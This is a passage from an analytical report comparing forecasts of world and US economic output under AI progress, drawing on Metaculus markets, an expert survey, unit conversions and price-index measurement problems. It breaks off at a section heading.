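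Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024) is harder to interpret because it states no price base. In February 2025, 15 forecasters gave a median of $28,300 per person, counting only biological humans, with quartiles of $20,300 and $52,700. World output per person in 2025 was about $14,400 at market exchange rates and $25,600 at PPP, so the median could represent either a doubling or a rise of about a tenth. Both are far below the 2100 estimate, but growth would have only five years to compound.

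### The Our World in Data tournament

The most detailed reasoning comes from a 2022 tournament on 30 statistics published by Our World in Data, including growth in world GDP per person. Metaculus ran it as a public contest, with an average of 19 forecasters per question, and separately hired nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2 percent of its users. Both groups made forecasts for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus bases the growth question on World Bank data adjusted for purchasing power, so its levels are not comparable with the market-rate GWP forecasts.

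The professionals' most common forecast for 2032 was business as usual. For 2052, the optimists among them expected output of about $60,000 per person, which would require growth of 4.2 percent a year. The median population forecasts on Metaculus imply that population growth would add 0.8 points a year from 2025 to 2040, so total output would grow by about 5 percent a year. This is a little slower than the 5.7 percent implied by the 2047 median.

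The professionals disagreed much more about 2122. They generally expected most countries to be about as advanced as Scandinavia is today, which would require only a few times today's output per person. Some calculated growth as high as 40 percent a year, which Metaculus translates into 78,000 times today's output per person. These figures don't match, because 40 percent growth for a century would multiply output about 400 trillion times, while a 78,000-fold rise takes about 12 percent a year. That 12 percent is close to the 11.6 percent annual growth needed to get from 2025 output to the 2100 estimate.

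A future in which most countries resemble Scandinavia and one in which output rises 78,000-fold can't both be typical. The professionals' reasoning therefore suggests a mix of people who expect ordinary growth and people who expect explosive growth, which could produce the 2100 estimate.

### A year of 30 percent growth

Several questions concern the year in which world output first exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. In November 2025, the 114 forecasters on Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) had a median of January 2055, with quartiles of December 2035 and 2123. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only 30 percent, but his test required more than ten such years, while the Metaculus question requires one.

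A single year of fast growth would also explain why this date is so close to the date for 6 percent average growth. After nine years at 3.5 percent, one year at 30 percent raises the ten-year average to 5.9 percent.

The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that no year of 30 percent growth will come before 2043. In Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, 37 forecasters gave him an 84 percent chance of winning in December 2024, which implies a 16 percent chance of such a year. The quartiles of the date forecast imply about 34 percent by then, if the probability rises evenly between 2035 and 2055. That is about twice the probability for almost the same event, though the two forecasts are 11 months apart.

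The probability was higher still on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In July 2025, traders in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave a 45 percent chance that this would happen before 2043. The market's creator is the person who made the bet with Caplan. Other versions of the market stood at 25 percent for a date before 2035, which agrees with the Metaculus date question, and 3 percent for a date before 2027. In *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years*, traders gave a 10 percent chance that output would grow tenfold in ten years, or 26 percent a year.

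The 2043 market had about 30 traders, and its price could stay wrong for a long time because anyone who thinks 45 percent is far too high has to leave play money in the market for up to 17 years to profit from being right.

The conditional forecasts are closer to Davidson's view. In October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), with 174 forecasters, gave a 58 percent chance of at least one year of 30 percent growth in the 15 years after human-level AI. Davidson gave a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if a virtual worker arrives. His test was stricter, so he was more confident than the forecasters that AI would speed up growth.

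The same page lists a forecast from 65 people that output will first exceed its previous peak by 25 percent about 3.4 years after AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the growth forecast for the fifth year after AGI, whose upper quartile is only 23 percent. Both could be right if the boom is brief, but a brief boom would not produce $396,000 trillion by 2100.

### What the record so far shows

The median forecast of $102 trillion for 2025 was within about 1 percent of the actual figure, $103 trillion. This is only weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because most of 2025 was over by September.

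The professionals forecast the 2023 economy less accurately. Following projections at the time, they expected many rich countries to fall into recession, but world output grew by 2.8 percent at market rates.

Metaculus has a good overall record on yes-or-no questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.127 for the community's forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. But this record comes from questions that have already closed, most of them about the near future, so it is weak evidence of skill at predicting output 75 years ahead.

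A better test will come in 2030. Output would have to grow by 5 percent a year from its 2026 level of about $106 trillion to reach the median forecast of $129 trillion. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.4 to 2.6 percent at market exchange rates, which would give about $117 trillion. If the IMF is right, the forecasters will have overestimated output by a tenth within five years and will have good reason to lower the 2047 median too.

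Forecasters are much less certain about the distant future. In Metaculus' *What will be the World GDP in 2028* (2018), the upper quartile was 1.3 times the lower one in March 2025. The ratio is 5.8 for 2047 and about 17 million for 2200.

### Incentives and the choice of forecasters

Nobody will know the answers to the two main questions until January 2048 and January 2100. Many of today's forecasters will not be alive for the second, so they have almost no reason to work hard on it for the sake of their scores. The Our World in Data tournament had the same problem. Metaculus paid $8,000 for accurate forecasts for 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025, but for 2032, 2052 and 2122 it could only offer $4,000 for good comments.

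The aggregates also include old forecasts, because a prediction stands until the person who made it updates or withdraws it. The 2047 question opened in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps only if people keep making them, and 52 participants in almost five years is about one new person a month. The aggregates date from between December 2024 and November 2025, so they don't reflect anything learned in 2026. New evidence of rapid AI progress would probably raise them, while another year of ordinary growth would lower them.

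Metaculus forecasters are not a random sample of informed people. Anyone can join, the site's main subjects include AI and effective altruism, and few people would forecast world output in 2100 without a prior interest in explosive growth. Metaculus says that its users often consider the possibility of a singularity, meaning runaway technological progress, and that most other sources are more conservative as a result.

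This could be an advantage, since the methods behind the statistical projections effectively rule out explosive growth. It could also be a shared bias, which taking the median can't remove. The 2047 forecast deserves more weight than the 2100 estimate because more people contributed to it, its quartiles are known, and it agrees with several other forecasts. The 2100 estimate mostly shows that more than half of a small group leaned towards explosive growth.

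## What economists and AI experts forecast when surveyed

Metaculus forecasts come mostly from volunteers, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, paid economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public to forecast US economic growth. The median economist expects growth of 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and 3.5 percent even if AI can outdo people at most kinds of work by 2030.

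### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had five groups:

- 69 economists, mostly specialists in AI or economic growth
- 27 engineers and researchers at AI companies
- 25 researchers on AI policy at American think tanks
- 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments
- 401 members of the American public

Karger and colleagues report the company and think-tank groups together as 52 "AI experts". They paid these experts and the economists $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours. They also offered prizes for the best written explanations, but paid nothing extra for accuracy.

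Only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts they contacted finished the survey, and 121 of those met the entry criteria. They also sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, 27 of whom were in the final sample. Only two of the economists came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the economists' median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

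The team that collected these modest forecasts does not dismiss the possibility of faster growth. Co-authors Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell have both written about how AI could make growth explosive, and the grant-maker that published Davidson's 2021 report paid for the survey.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Respondents read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

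- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, but more slowly than most people.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write novels good enough to publish after normal editing. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer, call-centre worker or bookkeeper can outperform AI. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can do housework in any home and the most delicate factory work.

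AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional in 2025. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how widely people would use it. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for AI's abilities.

They then forecast average growth in real US GDP for 2025–29 and 2045–49, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario in turn. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, but only a middle value for the other two scenarios.

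The scenarios specify AI's abilities in 2030 but not afterwards. The economists' 14 percent for the rapid scenario is therefore their probability that AI will have the abilities that scenario describes by 2030, not by mid-century. An economist could think rapid progress by 2030 unlikely and still expect AI to reach the same level by 2040.

### The growth forecasts

The table shows the forecasts for 2045–49. The brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile, so the typical respondent thought growth had an 80 percent chance of falling inside them.

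| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

For 2025–29, all four groups' overall medians are 2.4 or 2.5 percent, and their rapid-scenario medians are between 3.3 and 3.7 percent.

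The economists' overall forecast is close to the average of their scenario forecasts. They gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent, with median growth of 2.0 and 2.8 percent in 2045–49. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.8 + 0.14 × 3.5 = 2.6 percent

If they had expected 10 percent growth with rapid progress, the same calculation would give 3.5 percent. Their overall forecast is low partly because they think rapid progress is unlikely and partly because they expect it to add so little to growth.

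This forecast is still higher than most official ones. Karger and colleagues compare it with two long-run projections, one of them the OECD's, that put US growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Growth of 3.5 percent would be fast for a rich country, but the United States averaged about 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973, when its population was growing faster than it is now.

### Respondents who expect growth above 10 percent

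A minority of respondents, mostly AI experts, gave forecasts far from the medians. The AI experts disagree widely about what rapid AI progress would do to the economy. In that scenario, a quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more in 2045–49, and another quarter forecast 3.1 percent or less.

Three-quarters of the economists forecast growth of 4.5 percent or less, but a quarter of them gave at least a one-in-ten chance to growth of 10 percent or more.

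Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the three percentiles each person gave and combined the curves. In the rapid scenario, the chance of growth above 10 percent in 2045–49 is about 5 percent for economists, 10 percent for AI experts, 6 percent for superforecasters and 7 percent for the public. Taking all scenarios into account, the chance is around 1 percent for every group. Bell curves leave little room for extreme outcomes, so these figures are probably too low for respondents who see a small chance of an enormous boom.

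Even so, the surveyed forecasts are very far from those on Metaculus, where users gave a 43 percent chance that world output would double over some four-year period before 2050. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year.

### What the growth rates mean for the size of the economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a study it led with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, puts US GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion in the economists' rapid scenario and $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. The rapid-scenario figure is 25 percent higher, a gap about equal to the US economy's growth since 2016.

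Both totals imply that output in 2025 was about $24 trillion. In 2025 prices it was about $30 trillion, so the totals must be in the dollars of an earlier year. In 2025 dollars, they would be roughly $71 trillion and $56 trillion.

The range of outcomes is much wider than the gap between the economists' and AI experts' medians. If growth in the rapid scenario followed the economists' 10th percentile throughout, output in 2050 would be about $31 trillion in the survey's dollars, compared with about $107 trillion at their 90th percentile. An economy would be unlikely to stay at either extreme for 25 years. Output would triple between 2025 and 2050 on the AI experts' medians and grow 2.3-fold on the economists' medians.

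The main questions cover only the United States, so none of these figures is a forecast of gross world product. If the US economy alone followed the economists' rapid scenario, world output in 2050 would be about $14 trillion, or around 6 percent, higher. The effect would be larger if other countries used AI as widely, but the survey provides no evidence on how quickly they would. It also has no forecasts beyond 2050.

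### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Growth forecasters can disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how much capable AI would affect output. Tom Cunningham, who reviewed growth forecasts in 2025, concluded that they mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from their mean) into four parts.

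They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. The slow and moderate scenarios count as one, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The calculation starts with average growth in each scenario. A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so A's forecast counts for four-fifths of the rapid average:

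0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6 percent

The average without rapid progress, worked out the same way, is 2.24 percent.

If A and B both accepted these two averages and differed only in their probabilities, A would expect growth of 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 = 4.4 percent and B would expect 2.8 percent. Each forecast is 0.8 points from the midpoint, which gives a variance of 0.65. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore accounts for 11 percent of the total variance of 6.05.

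Disagreement about effects comes from the gaps between 8 and 6 percent and between 2.0 and 2.4 percent, and it accounts for 3 percent of the total. The rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it.

The next table sets this example beside the survey's results.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Example | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
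|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 3% | 16% | 19% | 31% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 79% | 75% | 65% |

In the survey, disagreement about AI's effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about its pace, whereas the forecasters in the example disagree mostly about pace. Most of the variance in the survey arises because each person is very unsure how fast the economy will grow, even when told how AI turns out.

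Disagreement about pace matters little partly because the economists expect AI to change growth little. For 2025–29, their average forecasts with and without rapid progress are only about 1 point apart, compared with 5.4 points in the example. People can therefore disagree strongly about the chance of rapid progress without much effect on their growth forecasts. Even if the gap were 5.4 points, disagreement about pace would be only about half as large as the disagreement about effects among these economists.

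The method probably counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. Two respondents could read the same description and picture different AI systems, especially in the rapid scenario, which has no upper limit. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because the written explanations suggested that respondents interpreted the scenarios in broadly similar ways.

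The problem is more serious for 2045–49. An economist who expects AI to stall after 2030 and one who expects it to keep improving for 20 years would give different growth forecasts for the same scenario, and the method would count the difference as disagreement about economics. The finding is therefore stronger for 2025–29.

### Whether respondents anchored on past growth

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth. Both this survey and the 2018 survey on growth to 2100 showed respondents charts of past growth. The superforecasters cited historical trends more often than any other reason.

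Anchoring would help explain why economists forecast such ordinary growth in the rapid scenario. They expect 3.3 percent a year to 2029, even though AI in that scenario can do the work of the best programmers and run companies, and robots can do most physical jobs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, by contrast, AI does 30 percent of human work and the economy grows by 15.4 percent in a single year.

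A check for typing errors may also have discouraged very high forecasts. Karger and colleagues emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent or extreme and invited them to reconsider. They set the upper limit for plausible growth at 30 percent a year, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Respondents could keep their answers, and the checks as a whole, which also removed inconsistent answers, changed the medians only a little. Among these groups, the largest change in the rapid scenario was in the superforecasters' median for 2045–49, which fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent.

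The respondents defended their forecasts mainly by arguing that new technology spreads slowly. Many economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration as drags on growth.

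These are good reasons to doubt a boom before 2030, but weaker reasons to doubt one in the late 2040s, when companies would have had 15 years or more to install the technology. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024.

The economists expect fewer people to work, which partly explains why they don't forecast faster GDP growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. Output per hour grows by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, faster than GDP. Some respondents also allowed for disasters, such as war, social collapse or a loss of control over AI, which helps explain why the economists' range starts at only 1 percent.

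Respondents also commonly argued that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. This raises the anchoring objection again, because the question is whether machines that can replace people would break the historical pattern. Bottlenecks are a better reason to expect slow growth, because they would limit output regardless of past growth rates. But respondents did not have to say which tasks would remain bottlenecks in the rapid scenario, where AI and robots could do almost everything.

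The 20% of respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2025–29 placed more emphasis on scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh ageing and political trouble. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world, partly because statisticians might not count output produced in space.

### How expert panels have done so far

Nobody can yet check how accurate these forecasts are. The superforecasters proved their skill on geopolitical questions that were resolved within a few years, which is limited evidence that they can predict growth 25 years ahead. But a later panel shows how expectations about AI have changed.

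In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys experts monthly, asked a different group of people a shorter version of the same questions. The table compares the median probabilities.

| Group | Slow progress, main survey | Slow progress, February 2026 | Rapid progress, main survey | Rapid progress, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
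| AI experts | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 41% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

All four groups forecast faster progress than before, and the experts and superforecasters shifted much more than the public. If the same people had changed their forecasts this much within a few months, it would suggest their earlier ones were too cautious.

However, part of the gap may come from the panels having different members. In June 2025, 361 experts in another survey gave averages of 30 percent for slow progress and 22 percent for rapid progress, closer to the February results than to the main survey's. Karger and colleagues consider both timing and the choice of respondents plausible explanations.

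Growth forecasts barely changed. The February economists still expected 2.5 percent for 2025–29, and their median for the rapid scenario was 3.0 percent instead of 3.3. For 2045–49, their overall median was 3.0 percent, half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow to the rapid scenario adds only 0.15 percentage points to the main survey's forecast for 2045–49.

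The February panel included more people who expected very fast growth. Assuming rapid progress, the median forecast among its 126 AI experts was 6 percent annual growth in 2045–49, and a quarter of them forecast at least 11 percent.

The main survey also included questions that can be scored early, such as US growth during 2026 and the annual revenue of the largest AI company at the end of that year. Accuracy on these questions will show which respondents are well informed about the present, but little about growth in the 2040s.

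Economists expect growth of 2.5 percent overall in 2025–29 and 3.3 percent with rapid AI progress. Their 80 percent range for the overall forecast runs from 1.0 to 4.0 percent, so five years of growth at 3.3 percent would be consistent with either forecast. This will make it hard to judge which was more accurate.

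## Comparing the forecasts on one scale

Forecasts of gross world product use different currencies, cover different places and answer different questions. Converting them to one unit removes only the first of these differences. It also does not settle what "real output" would mean in an economy that AI had transformed.

### Converting to 2020 dollars at market rates

Metaculus asks about gross world product in 2020 dollars at market exchange rates, which makes that a convenient common unit, though few other forecasters use it. The OECD's *Real GDP long-term forecast* is in 2021 dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), Roodman uses 1990 dollars at PPP, and O'Neill and colleagues use 2011 dollars.

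The safest way to convert is to keep a forecast's growth and replace its starting level. Ye, Tol and Wang's industrial-revolution case, for example, has output of about $3,300 trillion in 2100, in 2019 dollars at PPP. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Find output in the forecast's own unit for a year with known output in the new unit. The model's output in 2020 is about $132 trillion.
2. Divide to get the growth factor: 3,300 / 132 = 25.
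3. Multiply actual 2020 output, in 2020 dollars at market rates, by that factor: 25 × $86 trillion = $2,150 trillion.

Adjusting only for a year of inflation would have given a figure of more than $3,300 trillion, about 50% higher than the correct one. O'Neill and colleagues use the same method to join a data series in 2021 dollars to one in 2011 dollars, scaling the newer series so the two agree in 2022.

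This method assumes that output grows equally fast in both units. World growth in 2025 was half a percentage point faster with PPP weights than with market-rate weights. If that gap lasted, a forecast converted from PPP would be 11 percent too high by 2047 and 44 percent too high by 2100. The gap should shrink as poorer countries catch up. Their prices also tend to rise as they get richer, which raises their output at current exchange rates. *Long-run GDP growth framework and scenarios for the world economy* allows for this effect when it restates its PPP projection at market rates.

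Forecasts from the same website can use different price bases. On Metaculus, the median of 97 forecasters for world output in 2028 is $113 trillion in 2010 dollars, while the median for 2030 is $129 trillion in 2020 dollars. Part of the apparent growth between the two, nearly 7 percent a year, comes only from the change in price base.

### The common table

The table gives gross world product in trillions of 2020 dollars at market exchange rates. A projection extends past patterns, and a scenario works out what follows from chosen assumptions without giving a probability. A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens, and a crowd median is the middle of many people's forecasts. The last column lists anything the conversion adds to the source besides the change of unit.

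| Forecast | Kind | 2047 | 2100 | Added to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD baseline, Guillemette | Projection | 175 | 350 | Levels, calculated from growth rates |
| Historical model, Müller and colleagues | Projection (median) | 190 | 570 | Population growth |
| Growth survey, Christensen and colleagues | Crowd median (experts) | 190 | 610 | Population growth |
| Modest AI growth, O'Neill and colleagues | Scenario | 195 | 650 | Population growth; the path after 2050 |
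| Rapid AI progress by 2030, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Conditional forecast (US) | 200 to 230 | None | The effect on the world |
| ICT-like AI, Ye and colleagues | Scenario | None | 575 | A rough level, calculated from climate spending |
| Industrial-revolution-like AI, Ye and colleagues | Scenario | None | 2,150 | A rough level, calculated from climate spending |
| Ten years of 30 percent growth, Davidson's minimum for an explosion | Scenario | 860 | 5,200 | A start in 2040; 2 percent growth in other years |
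| Metaculus | Crowd median | 348 | 396,000 | Nothing |
| Baseline AGI, O'Neill and colleagues | Scenario | 1,100 | 8 million | Population growth; the path after 2050 |
| Intelligence explosion, O'Neill and colleagues | Scenario | 27,000 | 32 billion | Population growth; the path after 2050 |
| Very long-run extrapolation, Roodman | Projection (median) | Infinite | Infinite | Nothing |

Only Metaculus asked people directly for the level of output in both 2047 and 2100. The two largest finite figures for 2100 extend paths that end in 2050, and the extra 50 years multiply output on the baseline AGI path more than 4,000-fold. Those figures show how large output would be if growth of 18 or 30 percent a year continued until 2100, which no one has forecast.

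The figures for 2047 are much closer together than those for 2100. Excluding Roodman's forecast and the three scenarios with growth of 18 percent or more, they all fall between $175 trillion and $348 trillion.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

Several rows are medians, which can be far below the mean. The historical model gives a two-in-three chance that gross world product in 2100 will be between about $285 trillion and $1,150 trillion. If uncertainty about the growth rate is roughly bell-shaped, the mean is about $740 trillion, or 30 percent above the median, because faster growth adds more to output than equally slower growth subtracts. For Metaculus's 2047 forecast, the mean is at least 15 times the median.

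A high scenario is compatible with a low projection, because a person can think the scenario possible but unlikely. For example, Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that the default settings of GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, give 30 percent growth in gross world product by 2035. Yet Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

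Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expect US growth of 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s even if AI progress is rapid. The Metaculus median for 2047 implies world growth of 5.7 percent a year, without assuming rapid AI progress. The world can grow faster than the United States, but a gap that large probably reflects disagreement about what AI will do.

Extending the US forecast to the world requires another assumption, about how much other countries gain. In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy in 2047 is about 21 percent larger than in their overall forecast. Gross world product would be $200 trillion instead of $190 trillion if only the US economy gained, and $230 trillion if every country gained as much.

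AI is unlikely to raise productivity equally everywhere. Cunningham summarises an International Monetary Fund study, which estimates that AI could raise productivity more than four times as much in Luxembourg as in Romania, and an OECD study, which finds that gains in several large rich countries could be up to 50 percent smaller than in the United States and Britain, where finance and information services are a bigger part of the economy.

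Cunningham also lists 14 forecasts, from 0.07 to 30 percent, under the heading "Annual Excess Growth". Acemoglu's 0.07 is for total factor productivity in the United States, and another entry, 0.29, is for productivity in the euro area. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is the whole growth rate of an imaginary economy, not excess growth. The 1.5 points listed for Goldman Sachs is the bank's estimate for US labour productivity. Goldman Sachs's estimate for world GDP is 7 percent over ten years, or only about 0.7 points a year.

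### A mixture of slow and fast growth

An example shows how much the choice between median and mean can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to growth of 3 percent a year throughout the century, and a 20 percent chance to the same growth until 2040 and 20 percent a year after that. Output starts at $103 trillion in 2025, in 2020 dollars.

| GWP, trillions | 2047 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
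| Slow case | 198 | 950 |
| Fast case | 577 | 9.07 million |
| Median of the mixture | 198 | 950 |
| Mean of the mixture | 274 | 1.81 million |

The median is the slow case in both years, because that case has more than half the probability. The mean weights each case by its chance of happening:

2047: 0.8 × 198 + 0.2 × 577 = 274

2100: 0.8 × 950 + 0.2 × 9,070,000 ≈ 1,815,000

The mean is 38 percent above the median in 2047 and about 1,900 times the median in 2100. Nearly all of the 2100 mean comes from a future that the forecaster considers unlikely, and the slow case contributes only $760 trillion, or 0.04 percent.

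Averaging growth rates gives yet another answer. The fast case grows by an average of 16.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2100, so the mixture's average growth rate is 5.7 percent. Compounding that rate to 2100 gives about $6,500 trillion, far from the output in either case. Surveys about growth and surveys about the level of output can therefore seem to disagree even when the same people answer both.

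Moving the start of fast growth ten years earlier or later leaves both medians unchanged but changes the means substantially.

| Fast growth begins | Mean GWP in 2047 | Mean GWP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $690 trillion | $8.4 million trillion |
| 2040 | $274 trillion | $1.8 million trillion |
| 2050 | $198 trillion | $394,000 trillion |

Each ten-year delay in the start of AI-driven growth divides the mean for 2100 by about 4.6. If that growth starts in 2050, the mean is almost equal to the Metaculus median of $396,000 trillion. But this forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that output in 2100 will be $950 trillion, while the Metaculus median implies a 50 percent chance that it will be more than 400 times as much.

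The end date matters even more, so a mean for 2100 is only as reliable as the forecaster's guess about when fast growth would stop. If fast growth began in 2040 but growth returned to 3 percent in 2060, the fast case would reach about $20,000 trillion in 2100 and the mean would fall from $1.8 million trillion to $4,800 trillion. At today's energy use per dollar, 20 percent annual growth for the full 60 years would also require about ten times as much energy as the Earth intercepts from the Sun.

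### How price indexes add up changing goods

All these figures rest on the assumption that real output is a definite quantity, but statisticians cannot add loaves of bread to computers without choosing prices. The choice of prices matters little when the mix of goods changes slowly, but it can determine the answer when one good becomes vastly cheaper.

Suppose people spend $90 on food and $10 on computing. Over 20 years, food output stays the same, while computing output rises 100-fold and its price falls to a hundredth of what it was. People still spend $90 and $10.

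| Prices used to add up output | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|
| First year's prices | 990 percent |
| Last year's prices | 11 percent |
| Chained, with prices updated every year | 59 percent |

At first-year prices, the last year's computing is worth $1,000, so total output rises from $100 to $1,090. At last-year prices, the first year's computing is worth 10 cents, so total output rises from $90.10 to $100. Chaining compares each year with the next, using both years' prices, and multiplies the results.

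US statisticians moved to chaining in the 1990s. A 1995 explanation of the change, quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean*, lists the steep fall in computer prices as one reason. Growth estimates with a fixed base year had become very sensitive to the choice of year.

The blog post argues that real GDP mostly tracks goods technology has not transformed, because goods whose prices collapse lose weight in the index. On this view, GDP could grow steadily through a technological upheaval. Defenders of chaining can reply that the weights reflect what people care about. If people would rather spend another dollar on a restaurant meal than on more computing, a hundredfold rise in computing is worth little to them.

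Chaining has its own flaw, which is that measured growth can depend on the order in which goods are introduced. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, illustrates this in an interview with Epoch AI. He imagines two versions of American history that are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but in one the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Measured growth between 1950 and 2025 could differ between the two versions, even though both begin and end with the same goods.

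In a made-up economy with two goods, for example, tea takes 80 percent of spending and music 20 percent for the first ten years. Wealth then passes from tea drinkers to music lovers, and the shares swap. Over 20 years, the output of each good doubles. If tea doubles in the first decade and music in the second, chained output triples, because each good grows while it has a large share of spending. If music doubles first, each good grows while its share is small, and chained output rises by only 32 percent.

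Trammell's result is more general. Chained growth depends on the path unless everyone has the same, unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good at every income level. Otherwise, he says, any growth rate is possible between the same two endpoints, depending on the path. Real economies rarely change as abruptly as in the tea example, so this is a small problem for projections of 2 or 3 percent growth. It is a larger problem for a forecast in which most of the goods of 2100 don't exist yet.

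New goods can also hold measured growth down. Trammell says a typical good starts with a tiny share of spending, gains share as it gets cheaper, and loses it again once people have enough, as happened with food. At any time, the goods with the largest shares are those the economy can produce moderately well, so even if machines did all the work, GDP growth would depend on goods that were still fairly hard to make. He would find it strange if this kept growth near today's rate indefinitely, but he thinks it could hide rapid change for a while. He still thinks growth will more likely than not reach ten times its present rate within five decades.

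### How much better AI becomes

Statisticians also have to decide how much of a change in spending reflects better goods. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains the usual method, hedonic adjustment, which treats a computer or a car as a bundle of characteristics and compares prices for the same bundle. By this measure, US computer prices fell by about three-quarters from 2005 to 2018, although few buyers paid that much less for a new machine.

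AI is an extreme case. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the output of the US AI sector from its electricity use, the types of chips it runs and the cost of renting them, then adjusts for quality. The price of text from AI models with the same benchmark scores fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a complete answer fell by about 94 percent a year.

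| Measure of the US AI sector | 2023 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | $2.3 billion | $11.9 billion | 5 times |
| Output at current prices | $42 billion | $251 billion | 6 times |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.09 million | 10.7 million | 10 times |
| Output at 2023 prices, adjusted for quality | $42 billion | $31,200 billion | 744 times |

The last figure, $31 trillion, is larger than US economic output in 2025, which was about $30 trillion. At current prices, the AI sector made up less than 1 percent of that output. The figure is inflated for the same reason as the total in the computing example, because it values a fast-improving good at old prices. Nobody would have bought that quantity of AI services at 2023 prices.

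Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of this improvement passed directly into final goods, it would add 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound. The models' usefulness may not rise as much as their benchmark scores, and people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

They take seriously earlier research on computers and the internet, which found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain weak productivity growth. They expect AI to be different if it replaces workers. AI's price might then fall more slowly, since buyers would compare it with wages instead of with last year's models. Growth that official statistics now miss could suddenly appear in GDP.

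### Whether output used by machines counts

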